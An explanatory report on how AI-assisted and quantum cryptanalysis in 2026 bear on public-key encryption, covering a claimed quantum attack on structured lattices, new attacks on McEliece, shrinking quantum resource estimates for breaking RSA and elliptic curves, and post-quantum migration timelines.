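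Press reports disagree about what the number measures. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reported that the attack needs a computer with at least 2^1000 qubits, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Thoughtworks' *Anthropic's cryptography papers* mentions billions of reliable qubits. CIRG's assessment counts operations, which are steps in the calculation, and gives no number of qubits. A small computer can perform many operations if it runs for long enough, so the number of operations doesn't determine the number of qubits. Some quantum algorithms do need nearly as many qubits as operations, and the researchers who spoke to NPR may have been thinking of those. The attack is impossible in practice on any of these figures. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) gives a running time longer than the life of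 the galaxy.

CIRG's estimate also roughly indicates where the new attack would overtake the older ones. For n = 256, the base-2 logarithm of n is 8, so n^(log n) is 2^64. To reach the estimated 2^1000, the exponent must be about 16 times as large. The table below assumes this factor of 16 and a fixed rank of two. For the older attacks, it uses 2^(n/2), which matches the 128-bit security target of the smallest version of ML-KEM.

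| Degree n | Older attacks, 2^(n/2) | New attack, n^(16 log n) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1,024 |
| 1,024 | 2^512 | 2^1,600 |
| 4,096 | 2^2,048 | 2^2,304 |
| 8,192 | 2^4,096 | 2^2,704 |
| 65,536 | 2^32,768 | 2^4,096 |

In this illustration, the new attack starts to need fewer operations than the other somewhere between n = 4,096 and n = 8,192. Keys at those sizes would be 16 to 32 times as long as those of the smallest ML-KEM, and both attacks would need more than 2^2,000 operations. The real crossover is probably at even larger sizes, since CIRG considers 2^1,000 far too low.

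The comparison also depends on how designers make a scheme stronger. ML-KEM reaches its higher security levels by raising the rank from two to three and four while n stays at 256. Going from rank two to four doubles the exponent of the older attacks, from 128 to 256. The exponent of the new attack contains poly(k), so unless poly(k) grows more slowly than k, it at least doubles too and the new attack doesn't catch up. FN-DSA's designers instead doubled n from 512 to 1,024 without changing the rank. By the formulas in the table, this doubles the exponent of the older attacks but raises that of the new one by less than a quarter. Doubling n therefore favours the new attack, though FN-DSA would still be far out of its reach.

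The growth rate alone would not protect ML-KEM. Without the factor of 16 in the exponent, the cost at n = 256 would be 2^64 quantum operations, which is less than the older attacks need. With a factor of 2, it would be 2^128. The safety margin against this attack therefore comes from the rank and from constants in the exponent, and researchers often reduce such constants. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a similar point after the papers appeared, saying that the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether somebody can improve the dependence on the rank (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*).

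The attack needs a large quantum computer. Anthropic told CIRG that it had not found a faster way to attack any mainstream lattice scheme, structured or unstructured, with an ordinary computer. The slightly subexponential attacks that build on OpenAI's work are a separate result.

### What the machine-checked proofs cover

Anthropic tested the attack on HAWK-256 by running it, but nobody can run this one. Ryan told the Wall Street Journal that such findings are hard to verify because the machines they need don't exist yet, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. Anthropic instead published proofs that a computer can check. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that the proofs cover the papers' main claims and use Lean 4, a programming language for writing mathematical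 proofs. The Lean program accepts a proof only if each step follows from the definitions and earlier steps.

Someone still has to check that the definitions describe the right problem. If the formal version of Module-LWE differed from the one cryptographers use, even a flawless proof could be irrelevant. A proof about growth rates also doesn't show what resources the attack would need at n = 256. CIRG's figure comes from a separate estimate, in which its members used AI models to optimise the attack and calculate its requirements.

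Anthropic sent the work to several CIRG members on 16 November, two weeks before publication. CIRG calls its statement an initial assessment and describes the algorithm as Anthropic's "claim", but it raises no specific doubt about the proof.

### Why confidence in unstructured lattices rose

The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that the other three papers made Anthropic more confident in unstructured lattices. CIRG agrees that they strengthen the theory behind this kind of cryptography. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, the papers show how solving one lattice problem can help solve another, and they refine estimates of how well existing techniques work.

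Links between problems can also raise confidence in encryption. If any method for breaking a scheme could be used to solve a famous hard problem, then every failed attempt on that problem is evidence that the scheme is secure. Regev's 2005 proof established such a link for learning with errors, but the link was loose. An attacker who broke a scheme slightly faster than expected would not necessarily be able to solve the hard problem any faster, so the proof provides little evidence about the security of keys of a particular length, though a tighter link would provide more.

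The second reason is that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on the unstructured schemes. CIRG calls this, together with the new theory, "meaningful evidence" that the schemes are secure. A failed search is stronger evidence if it was thorough. A model that stopped early, as Mythos first did on AES, would also have found nothing. CIRG therefore asked AI companies to publish which approaches they tried, which systems they could not break and how much effort they spent on each.

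Attacks on unstructured lattices have also improved slightly. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 29 September 2026) presents an algorithm for ordinary computers that takes about 2^(n/ln ln n) steps, up to a constant in the exponent. It distinguishes the published values from random numbers when the errors are small enough relative to the modulus. The gain over exponential time is tiny at realistic sizes, because ln ln n is only 1.8 when n is 512 and 2.6 when n is a million. Hu notes that the analysis assumes the rows of A are independent, so it doesn't directly apply to ML-KEM.

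### A warning or a "nothingburger"

Anthropic said that it had tried and failed to turn the algorithm into a practical threat, and that ML-KEM and ML-DSA are still among the strongest public-key methods available. But it also wrote that the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", and called them a limited signal that people may find further weaknesses. CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon.

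Aaronson (2026) made the strongest early statement in *Now It Can Be Told*, writing before the papers appeared that, if the result was correct, some of the main post-quantum methods were "not really 'post-quantum' at all". He already expected the attack to be impractical, but he knew little more than the main paper's title and did not yet know how steeply the required computation grows with the rank. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, described the mathematics as only slightly weakened.

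Mert Mumtaz, who runs a company that provides infrastructure for the cryptocurrency Solana, called the research "a complete NOTHINGBURGER that scared a bunch of people for no reason". He wrote this before the papers came out and repeated it afterwards. He is right that nobody's data or money was at risk. But CIRG and Anthropic are concerned that the attack could be improved, and he gave no reason to think it can't be.

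The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had received a draft, considered the research very significant. But he criticised how Anthropic handled its publication, asking why the company had let rumours about broken encryption go unanswered for several days.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, called the findings "for now galactic, but nevertheless serious", according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers*. He was thinking mainly of homomorphic encryption (calculation with encrypted data). Its efficient schemes, such as BFV and CKKS, rely on Ring-LWE, the structured version of learning with errors. GSW relies on the plain version, so it is unaffected, but it is very inefficient. Homomorphic encryption would therefore lose much more efficiency by giving up the structured version than key exchange would, where many users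 could tolerate FrodoKEM's extra 29,000 bytes.

Some asymptotic results have become practical, but others have not. Researchers took only six years to get from the 2013 algorithm for certain discrete logarithms to the 30,000-bit record. In 2019, David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven published the asymptotically fastest known way to multiply whole numbers, but nobody uses it. In their original version, the new method applies only to numbers with more than 2^(1729^12) digits. Anthropic's algorithm is much closer to being useful. In the illustration above, reducing its exponent by a factor of eight would make it competitive with older attacks, but the true factor is larger, and the attacker would still need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists.

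## Whether all public-key encryption could fail, and how soon

If one public-key method fails, its users can switch to another, as long as a secure one remains. In September 2026, an essay from AI Frontiers argued that AI might one day leave no secure method to switch to. The essay builds on an old idea in complexity theory that public-key encryption may be impossible even though other kinds of cryptography are possible.

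### Five possible worlds

In 1995, the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds that differ in which problems are hard. Nobody has proven which one we live in.

| World | What is hard | What cryptography people can have |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithmica | Nothing whose solution is quick to check | Almost none |
| Heuristica | Some problems, but hard cases are too rare to find | Almost none |
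| Pessiland | Many random problems, but nobody can make a hard one together with its answer | Almost none |
| Minicrypt | Reversing certain functions that are easy to compute (one-way functions) | Symmetric encryption, hashing, signatures |
| Cryptomania | Also some problems with a secret shortcut | All of these and public-key encryption |

"Almost none" allows for methods such as the one-time pad, whose secret key must be as long as all the messages it protects combined. In Pessiland, people can make puzzles that no one can solve, including themselves, so the puzzles are useless for encryption. In Minicrypt, people can make hard puzzles whose answers they know, but they must already share a secret with the person they are writing to.

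Learning parity with noise shows why public-key encryption demands more than symmetric encryption. It is a version of learning with errors in which every number is 0 or 1 and a fixed share of the published results are wrong. According to *Beyond LWE*, symmetric encryption is possible if the problem stays hard when almost half the results are wrong. Michael Alekhnovich's 2003 public-key scheme needs errors to be much rarer, about one in √n for a secret of n bits, so that the owner can still read the message. Rare errors also help the attacker. With n = 10,000, one result in 100 is wrong, and an attacker who picks 10,000 results and hopes they are all right succeeds about once in 2^145 attempts. If a quarter of the results were wrong, the same attack would succeed about once in 2^4150 attempts. Better attacks exist, but they also work best when errors are rare.

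Nobody is likely to prove soon that we live in Minicrypt, because that would require proving that one-way functions exist, which would also prove that P does not equal NP. Impagliazzo's worlds also ignore whether an attack is practical. An attack that took n^100 operations would count as fast by his definition, but for n = 2,048 it would need 2^1100 operations. The more practical worry for users is that attackers with real computers might break every known public-key method.

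### What would survive

AES and hashing would survive in Minicrypt. So would digital signatures, although they use public keys, because a signer can make them from any good hash function. To sign a three-bit message with Leslie Lamport's method from the 1970s, the signer picks six secret random numbers, arranges them in three pairs and publishes the hash of each number. To sign 101, she reveals the second number of the first pair, the first of the second and the second of the third. Anyone can hash these numbers and compare the results with the published list. A forger who wants to sign 100 needs the first number of the third pair, but he has only its hash.

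Each such key can safely sign only one message, since signing 101 and then 010 would reveal all six numbers. Ralph Merkle solved this by hashing many one-time public keys together in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single hash remains for the owner to publish. SLH-DSA, which NIST standardised in 2024, uses a more elaborate version. *Beyond LWE* lists SLH-DSA's sizes at the lowest security level as 32 bytes for the public key and 7,856 or 17,088 bytes for a signature.

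AI Frontiers therefore expects that people in Minicrypt could still sign code, update software and use cryptocurrencies. They would first have to replace their signature schemes, because most of these systems now use RSA or elliptic curves.

Without public-key encryption, strangers would lose the ability to start a private conversation, though Merkle found a partial substitute. Alice sends Bob a billion puzzles, each of which takes a billion operations to solve and contains a serial number and a key. Bob solves one at random and announces its serial number, and Alice looks up the key. An eavesdropper has to solve half the puzzles on average, which takes 5 × 10^17 operations. At a billion operations per second, that is 16 years for one machine but only six days for a thousand. Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich proved in 1989 that one-way functions used as black boxes can never give the strong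 protection of public-key encryption. Later work showed that no scheme built this way can improve on Merkle's, in which the eavesdropper's work grows as the square of Alice and Bob's.

In practice, people would need to meet or use an intermediary to share a secret key. Two Signal users could scan a code from each other's phones. For the web, an AI Frontiers essay describes a service that shares a secret key with each user on something like a SIM card, then sends a new key to both the browser and the website for each visit. That service could read everything and impersonate anyone, and a government could order it to do so. The essay proposes splitting the role among five providers in different countries, so that at least three would have to cooperate to reconstruct a key. This would still be weaker than today's end-to-end encryption, which requires no trust in a provider.

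### Few problems and few attackers

The argument that AI could take us to Minicrypt starts from the fact that few problems are suitable for public-key encryption. On his blog Cryptography Engineering, the cryptographer Matthew Green counts only a handful: factoring, discrete logarithms, lattices and codes. One-way functions, by contrast, are easy to invent. The designer of a symmetric cipher can scramble data in messy ways, but a public-key scheme can't be as messy because the private key's owner needs an easy way to reverse it.

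The strongest reply is that these problems differ, and a break in one has usually not broken the others. However, problems that look unrelated can share a weakness. For example, Shor's quantum algorithm breaks both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. *Beyond LWE* finds that a fast quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem would also solve many lattice problems and, under certain conditions, break schemes such as CSIDH, which use maps between elliptic curves. The survey finds no way to use such an algorithm against the main code-based schemes.

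The argument also depends on how few people have looked for attacks. The main online archive for cryptography papers received about 2,300 submissions in 2025. AI Frontiers infers from this that the field has a few thousand active researchers, with perhaps a few hundred in any one branch of post-quantum cryptography. AI systems could add far more working hours and follow up every tedious lead. Green thinks too few people have analyzed even RSA for anyone to be certain that no better attack exists.

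Factoring is the hardest case for this argument. Intelligence agencies have had a strong motive to study it since the 1970s, and nobody has published a generally faster practical method since the number field sieve, though an agency that had found one would probably have kept it secret. The newer problems have had less attention, and two of them provide precedents.

### SIKE

SIKE used maps between elliptic curves, called isogenies. Two people started from the same curve, and each followed a secret chain of isogenies and published the curve where it ended. Each also had to publish where their chain sent certain points, so that the other person could follow their own chain starting from that curve. In 2022, after SIKE had reached the fourth round of NIST's process, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used this extra information and a theorem from 1997 to recover the secret chain. The same year,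 Ward Beullens broke the smallest version of Rainbow, a signature scheme that had been a finalist in that process, in an average of 53 hours on a laptop.

These breaks show that existing mathematics can defeat a respected scheme completely and without warning. They are weaker evidence about older problems, since the method behind SIKE was about a decade old. The attack also doesn't work on isogeny schemes that publish no such points.

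In February 2023, the forum user Doge Protocol asked in *Hypothetical scenario; Post AI cryptography?* whether AI could have broken SIKE sooner. The evidence so far suggests not, since no model in CryptanalysisBench carried out even the published attack within the time limit.

### McEliece

Robert McEliece's scheme, proposed in 1978, uses an error-correcting code, which adds extra bits to a message so that the receiver can repair damage. With the parameters of the smallest version of Classic McEliece, the scheme's modern form, the sender turns 2,720 bits into 3,488 and deliberately flips 64 of them. The receiver can find the flipped bits because she knows the code's hidden structure, which looks random to everyone else. An attacker can guess 2,720 positions that weren't flipped and use them to solve for the message, but this works only about once in 2^143 attempts.

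*Quasipolynomial Cryptanalysis of the McEliece Cryptosystem* (Ghoshal, Ishai and colleagues, August 2026) presented a quick test for the hidden structure. A simpler version of the idea uses the points (1, 1), (2, 4), (3, 9) and (4, 16). The parabola through the first three is y = x², which correctly predicts the fourth. With four random points, the prediction would almost always fail. The real test sets aside one column of the public key, finds polynomials that vanish in a particular way at all the other columns, and checks whether they also vanish at the one set aside.

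Ivezic (2026), in *A New Classic McEliece Distinguisher Undercuts Generic Decoding*, reports that the test needs an estimated 2^114 to 2^124 operations, depending on the version. Decoding the message as if the code were random takes 2^151 to 2^287. The test also needs between 13 and 380 exabytes of memory. It only recognises a McEliece key, although AI Frontiers describes the August estimates as the work needed to find the key. The designers had never claimed that their keys look random, but they had argued that attacking the structure takes more work than ordinary decoding. Ivezic points out that this defence no longer holds.

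The main idea came from people, who found it after failing to build a protocol for searching a database privately. They say OpenAI's Codex then checked the results, improved the efficiency, drafted some of the proofs and wrote the code for experiments. So this result is weaker evidence of what AI can discover than the attack on HAWK is.

Ghoshal and colleagues also sketched a way to decrypt a message by adding the encrypted message to the public key and using the test to find the flipped bits. They could prove that the test accepts the unflipped positions but not that it rejects the flipped ones, although it rejected all the flipped ones in 1,769 of 1,800 trials. They could not run the whole attack even on a small key of the right kind.

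On 20 August, Vedenev (2026), in *Extending Distinguishing to Key Recovery for Subfield Subcodes of GRS codes*, proposed a way to recover the key itself. Within a week, Apon (2026), in *An Algebraic-Geometry Lower Bound against the ePrint:2026/1747 McEliece Key-Recovery Attack*, showed that the attack's equations were not independent. The later equations added almost no new information, so the attack would need more than 2^1500 operations for the largest version. In October, Vedenev replaced the method and wrote that Apon's objections no longer applied. His latest estimate is 2^90 to 2^101 operations, not counting memory access.

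*Beyond LWE* cites higher estimates, of 2^127 to 2^145 operations, from *Bit Operation Cost of "Holdout" Key-Recovery Attacks Against Classic McEliece* (Saarinen, 2026). It also reports that different ways of accounting for memory change the estimate for a single calculation by a factor of about 2^30. By one estimate, a run would need 100 terabytes to 1.5 petabytes of memory and take 7 to 420 years on a hypothetical machine. Even the lowest figures assume that patterns seen in systems with up to ten million unknowns continue in systems at least 27,000 times larger.

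Researchers have recovered many small keys, however. The Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates published 204 practice keys for a contest that ended in 2024. In an August 2026 talk, *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen reported that a method he had discovered through experiments with AI recovered one of the hardest-looking keys in about six minutes on a laptop. The contest had labelled its keys by how much computation a brute-force search would take, which is a poor guide to their real security. *Packing Stern into L2* (2026) reports that MiniMax raised the total recovered to 94 keys in November, and it pushed the record further with graphics chips. The number of extra bits the code adds, a rough measure of size, is 153 for the largest key recovered in that paper and 768 for the smallest version of Classic McEliece.

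The designers have reason to distrust bold claims. The Classic McEliece Team's *Notes on recent speculation that a mceliece348864 key-recovery attack uses only 2^610* (2026), which predates the August attack, lists two decades of enthusiastic papers on algebraic attacks, including one from 2002 that called its methods an important threat to AES. But on 29 September 2026, Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, which had recommended McEliece since 2020, advised against using it in new products because of the new results. The BSI said the results enabled no practical attack on the versions it recommended and didn't affect ML-KEM, FrodoKEM or HQC. HQC also uses codes, but its decoding method is public and it doesn't depend on hiding a structure.

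McEliece supports the claim that a long record of failed attacks can mislead. *Beyond LWE* judges that structural attacks on it advanced more between 2024 and October 2026 than in the previous four decades. McEliece is weaker evidence that AI caused these advances, because they began with human work in 2024.

### Practising on small ciphers

AI companies improve their models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and a program rewards the attempts that succeed. AI Frontiers argues that cryptanalysis suits this method because a program can check whether a key decrypts the message. Developers can start with weakened ciphers and gradually strengthen them. Saarinen makes the same point about mathematics in general.

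A model learns nothing from a task if every attempt fails. Training on small RSA numbers only partly solves this, because a model can earn the reward by factoring them with known methods. A developer could reward speed instead, but a program is often faster because of better engineering rather than a new idea, as in the factoring records of September 2026. Improvements that appear only at enormous sizes, such as the quantum algorithm for structured lattices, can't be rewarded this way because nobody can run them.

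Defenders also benefit when a claimed attack is easy to check. When a paper claimed in June 2026 to break HAWK in polynomial time, Saarinen spent two days implementing the attack with two AI models. The attack succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials on a tiny version of HAWK and in none of 51 trials when he doubled the size. These results led him to the faulty assumption in the paper.

### What AI's mathematical results imply

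AI Frontiers lists several recent successes in mathematics. Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which said that certain maps made of polynomials can always be undone by other polynomials. OpenAI listed ten problems that its Astra model had solved or made progress on. The essay also counts the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow, as solved by an unreleased OpenAI model.

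These results weaken the argument that AI must fail wherever experts have failed for decades, but they don't show that a shortcut for factoring exists. Bas Westerbaan, a cryptographer at Cloudflare, replied in Doge Protocol's thread in 2023 that if a problem has no much faster solution, even a future AI can't find one. Nobody has proven that factoring is such a problem, and Shor's algorithm shows that it has structure at least a quantum computer can exploit.

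Green wrote in July 2026 that models were mostly applying known tools more thoroughly and had not yet shown groundbreaking intuition about symmetric ciphers, though he saw no sign of a limit to their abilities. The lattice algorithm came four months later and achieved a speed-up that experts had sought for years, so his description may already be too cautious for public-key cryptography.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about how evenly prime numbers are spread, would not by itself endanger RSA. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and a standard formula predicts about 78,628. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error at that point is at most about 550. An attacker could use this bound to estimate how many primes there are, but not to find which of them divide the number in an RSA public key.

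She doesn't need the proof to use a factoring method that works only if the hypothesis is true, because she can run it today and multiply the factors to check the answer. In 1976 Gary Miller published a test for prime numbers whose guaranteed speed depends on a generalised form of the hypothesis, and programmers have used a randomised variant for decades without waiting for a proof. The proof might introduce ideas that somebody could turn into a factoring algorithm, but that would be a separate discovery.

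### Forecasts

Early forecasts on NIST's forum were sceptical. In February 2023, an engineer at the chipmaker Infineon, who had trained a small language model to write cryptography abstracts, doubted that such systems would break anything in the near future. Mike Ounsworth of the security company Entrust expected AI to speed up the discovery of better factoring and lattice algorithms, but thought these would have to be consistent with existing security proofs. Those proofs offer limited reassurance, because they assume that the underlying problems are hard.

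In February 2025, Apon predicted on the same forum that learning algorithms would not appreciably solve learning with errors. Sophie Schmieg of Google agreed, and the prediction has held up for networks trained on encrypted data. Apon also thought that breaking hard problems was very different from the routine tasks AI might take over from cryptographers. Seventeen months later, he was among the first to confirm the attack on HAWK.

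In *Is AI a threat to our current encryption standards?*, Cheng suggests that a talented codebreaker using AI might stumble on a combination of existing ideas that helps crack RSA, and that AI may threaten encryption before quantum computers do. He gives no probability, and his company sells post-quantum products. He adds that post-quantum methods will probably resist AI too, but that prediction looks less safe after the events of 2026. According to Ivezic, Cheng's company called McEliece "the most secure PQC algorithm available" 23 days before the August paper appeared.

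Nobody has published a generally faster practical factoring method in about 36 years. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of a first success after a run of failures, gives a crude base rate of 1 in 38, or 2.6%, for the next year. If AI did the equivalent of ten years of past work in that year, the rule would give 21%. These figures are probably too high for a practical break of RSA-2048, because the rule doesn't account for the possibility that no faster method exists, and a new method might still be far too slow for keys of that size. The undisclosed weaknesses of 5 December could raise or lower the estimate once the details are known.

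In October 2026, Buterin called an AI-found break within two years "plausible". That could mean a 5% or a 50% chance, and it doesn't indicate whether other methods would survive.

Forecasts of a general failure are even vaguer. On 30 July 2026, two days after the HAWK announcement, Cong Ling, a co-author of the mistaken June paper on HAWK, wrote that one could imagine a worst case in which AI breaks every cryptosystem designed by humans. He did not say how likely this was or when it might happen. AI Frontiers says that AI appears to have "a real shot" at showing that every relevant algorithm is breakable, but it gives no date either.

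A general failure in practice would include a break of RSA-2048, so it can't be more likely than that break alone. How much less likely it is depends on whether the methods would fail for a common reason. Suppose that five families of methods each had a 10% chance of being broken within a decade. If the failures were independent, the chance of all five being broken would be 1 in 100,000. Adding a 1% chance of a single discovery that broke them all would raise this to slightly more than 1%. The 10% and 1% are illustrations, not estimates, but they show that anyone who expects a general failure needs a reason to expect such a discovery. The attacks of 2026 have each exploited the structure of only one family.

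AI Frontiers describes how all public-key encryption could also fail without a common cause. NIST says new algorithms have historically taken 10 to 20 years to come into general use. If AI systems found a serious flaw in each replacement sooner than that, users would never have a sound method in place, even if public-key encryption remained possible in principle.

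## How long it takes to replace broken encryption

Cryptographers have known since 1994 that a large quantum computer running Shor's algorithm would break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. They also know what to use instead, yet the replacement is still unfinished. This gives a rough idea of how long users need to switch, even with advance warning.

### The shrinking quantum computer

Quantum computers make frequent errors, so engineers combine many physical qubits into one reliable logical qubit. Running time depends mainly on the number of Toffoli gates, which flip one qubit if two others are both 1.

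Gidney and Ekerå (2019) estimated in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* that a machine with 20 million physical qubits could factor an RSA-2048 number in eight hours. With the same assumptions about hardware, Gidney (2025) cut the estimate to under a million qubits in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million*, with a running time of under a week.

Much of the saving comes from a change in the arithmetic. Researchers had assumed that calculating modulo a 2,048-bit number takes at least 2,048 logical qubits. In 2024, three French cryptographers showed how to calculate modulo many small primes instead and keep only an approximate result. Their method needed about two trillion Toffoli gates, which Gidney reduced to 6.5 billion. His design keeps 1,280 of its roughly 1,400 logical qubits in dense storage, where each takes 430 physical qubits instead of 1,352.

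A quantum computer could break elliptic curves more easily than RSA because the attack uses much shorter numbers, even though a 256-bit curve resists ordinary computers slightly better than RSA-2048 does. On 31 March 2026, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, mostly from Google, estimated in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break the curve that Bitcoin uses. One of their designs uses 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other uses 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates.

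At 15 microseconds per gate, these would take 23 and 18 minutes. Half the calculation doesn't depend on the victim's key, so an attacker could do that half in advance and finish 9 to 12 minutes after seeing the key. Bitcoin takes about ten minutes on average to record a transaction, so a thief could sometimes redirect a payment before it went through.

The same day, Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026) proposed a much smaller machine in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*. Most of them work at Oratomic, a company in California. The machine's qubits are single atoms that lasers can move next to one another, which allows more efficient error correction. Cloudflare (2026) puts the requirement at three or four physical qubits per logical qubit, compared with about a thousand in typical superconducting designs.

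But quantum computers that use atoms as qubits are slow, and one with 11,961 qubits would take about 264 days to break one elliptic-curve key. The paper's figures for time per gate imply about two and a half years for the smallest design, with 9,739 qubits. A machine with 26,000 qubits could do it in ten days if it ran many operations in parallel, though Cain and colleagues call that estimate preliminary.

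*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimates that about 23,000 cat qubits could factor an RSA-2048 number in about three days. Cat qubits are designed to suppress one of the two basic types of quantum error, and the main estimate assumes that this type never occurs.

| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Time per key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
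| Gidney, May 2025 | RSA-2048 | under 1 million | under a week |
| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit curve | under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit curve | 11,961 | 264 days |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit curve | 26,000 | 10 days |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | RSA-2048 | 102,000 | 97 days |
| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 23,000 | 3 days |

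The rows assume different hardware, and nobody has built any of these machines. Cain and colleagues report that physicists have trapped 6,100 atoms in one array, but didn't compute with them, and have run error-corrected computations on up to 500 atoms. In the NIST forum thread *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* (2026), Ivezic put the longest error-corrected calculation so far at about 10,000 operations. Gidney's attack on RSA-2048 would need 650,000 times as many, and Google's faster attack on elliptic curves would need 7,000 times as many.

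Experts disagree about how quickly engineers will close this gap. *Quantum computing and blockchains*, published by a16z crypto, which invests in cryptocurrency companies, argues that people often exaggerate how soon such a computer will arrive. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) cites a forecast that a 256-bit curve will first be broken between 2027 and 2033. Gidney did not expect a large enough machine by 2030 but still supported phasing out vulnerable methods from that year, writing, "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow".

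### Google's secret circuits

Google's researchers published their earlier designs in full, but this time they withheld the circuits, the exact lists of operations, because they thought attackers might use them. They still wanted to publish the computing resources an attack would need, since users who overestimate them may put off replacing their encryption. Babbush and Neven (2026) say in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that Google consulted the US government before publishing.

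To show that the circuits existed, the team published a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers. The proof shows that the program ran correctly and produced 5, but does not reveal whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

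Google's secret input was a circuit for adding two points on the curve, the operation that makes up most of the attack's computation. An ordinary computer can simulate this circuit on one pair of points at a time, while a quantum computer would run it on a superposition of many pairs. Google's program tested the circuit on 9,024 pairs, checked the answers and counted the qubits and gates. It derived the test pairs from a hash of the circuit, so the researchers couldn't choose pairs that a faulty circuit would add correctly. The proof does not cover the figure of 500,000 physical qubits, which depends on assumptions about future hardware.

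The proof was reliable only if the program was correct. In April, Trail of Bits used bugs in the program to forge a proof of an impossible circuit with no Toffoli gates. One bug let gates go uncounted, and another let the circuit erase qubits in a way that real quantum gates can't. Google fixed the program, and Trail of Bits says the bugs don't affect Google's scientific claims.

Others soon had circuits comparable to Google's. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026), published in June, gives a full design that uses about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and 6.5 to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. Long and colleagues describe an open contest in which more than 100 people, working with AI agents, improved a circuit for a slightly easier version of the task. Participants competed to minimise the number of qubits multiplied by the number of gates.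 By 26 July, they had reduced this product to 1.5 billion, about half of Google's 3 billion. A version adapted to Shor's algorithm reached about 2 billion. AI can therefore bring a quantum break closer by reducing the size of the quantum computer required.

In April, Valsorda (2026) predicted in *A Cryptography Engineer’s Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines* that others would rediscover and improve the circuit before anyone could run it. He was right about the rediscovery, which took about two months. Google's announcement may have helped by showing what was achievable.

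### Why signatures take longer

By April 2026, over 65% of the human traffic reaching Cloudflare, which relays traffic for many websites, used post-quantum encryption. In 2022, two years before NIST finished the standards, Cloudflare turned it on for all the sites it serves. A browser and a server agree on new keys for every connection, and if one of them doesn't support the new method, they can use the old one. Browser makers and companies like Cloudflare could therefore make much of the switch by updating their own software.

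Replacing signatures involves more organisations. A website proves its identity with a certificate signed by a certificate authority, and browsers have a built-in list of authorities to trust. The authority, the website and the browser all have to support the new signatures, which are also much larger. The smallest version of ML-DSA has signatures of 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 bytes for a 256-bit elliptic curve, and engineers designed many protocols for the smaller size. To save space on the web, Cloudflare plans to introduce Merkle Tree Certificates in mid-2027. With these, an authority signs a batch of certificates at once, and each website sends a short list of hashes to show that its certificate is in the batch.

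New signatures don't protect people whose software still accepts the old ones. An attacker who can forge elliptic-curve signatures can present a forged old-style certificate, a form of downgrade attack. Operators therefore have to turn off the old methods, then replace any passwords and access tokens that those methods exposed. Public websites can't easily turn off the old methods while some visitors still use old browsers. Hardware is even harder to change. Intel and AMD processors have features that let customers check what a remote server is running, and Valsorda doubts that manufacturers will replace the keys for those features in time.

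The official deadlines reflect these difficulties. Biometric Update's *Anthropic's findings leave digital identity's post-quantum transition on track* describes a June 2026 US executive order that gives federal agencies an extra year for signatures. MeriTalk reports that a White House budget office memo issued that month set the same dates, with a later date for less important systems.

| Organisation | Target |
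| --- | --- |
| US government, most important systems | Key agreement by the end of 2030, signatures by the end of 2031 |
| US government, other systems | 2035 |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre | Initial planning by 2028, high-priority systems by 2031, everything by 2035 |
| Google | 2029 |
| Cloudflare | 2029, including signatures |

Google set its target a few days before it published its elliptic-curve estimate, according to SecurityWeek. Cloudflare set its target a week after the estimate came out. The British agency kept its dates after Anthropic announced its lattice algorithm.

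### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca devised a way to tell whether a migration to new encryption will finish in time to stop "harvest now, decrypt later". Let x be the number of years data must stay secret, y the number of years the migration will take, and z the number of years until someone can break the current encryption. If x + y is greater than z, an eavesdropper who records everything will be able to read some of the data while it must still be secret.

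Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 15 years (x), needs eight years to replace its encryption (y), and uses encryption that attackers will be able to break ten years from now (z). Then x + y is 23, which is 13 more than z. A record sent today should stay secret until year 15, but an eavesdropper who saved it can read it in year 10. A record sent in year 8, just before the hospital finishes the replacement, should stay secret until year 23, so she can read it 13 years too early.

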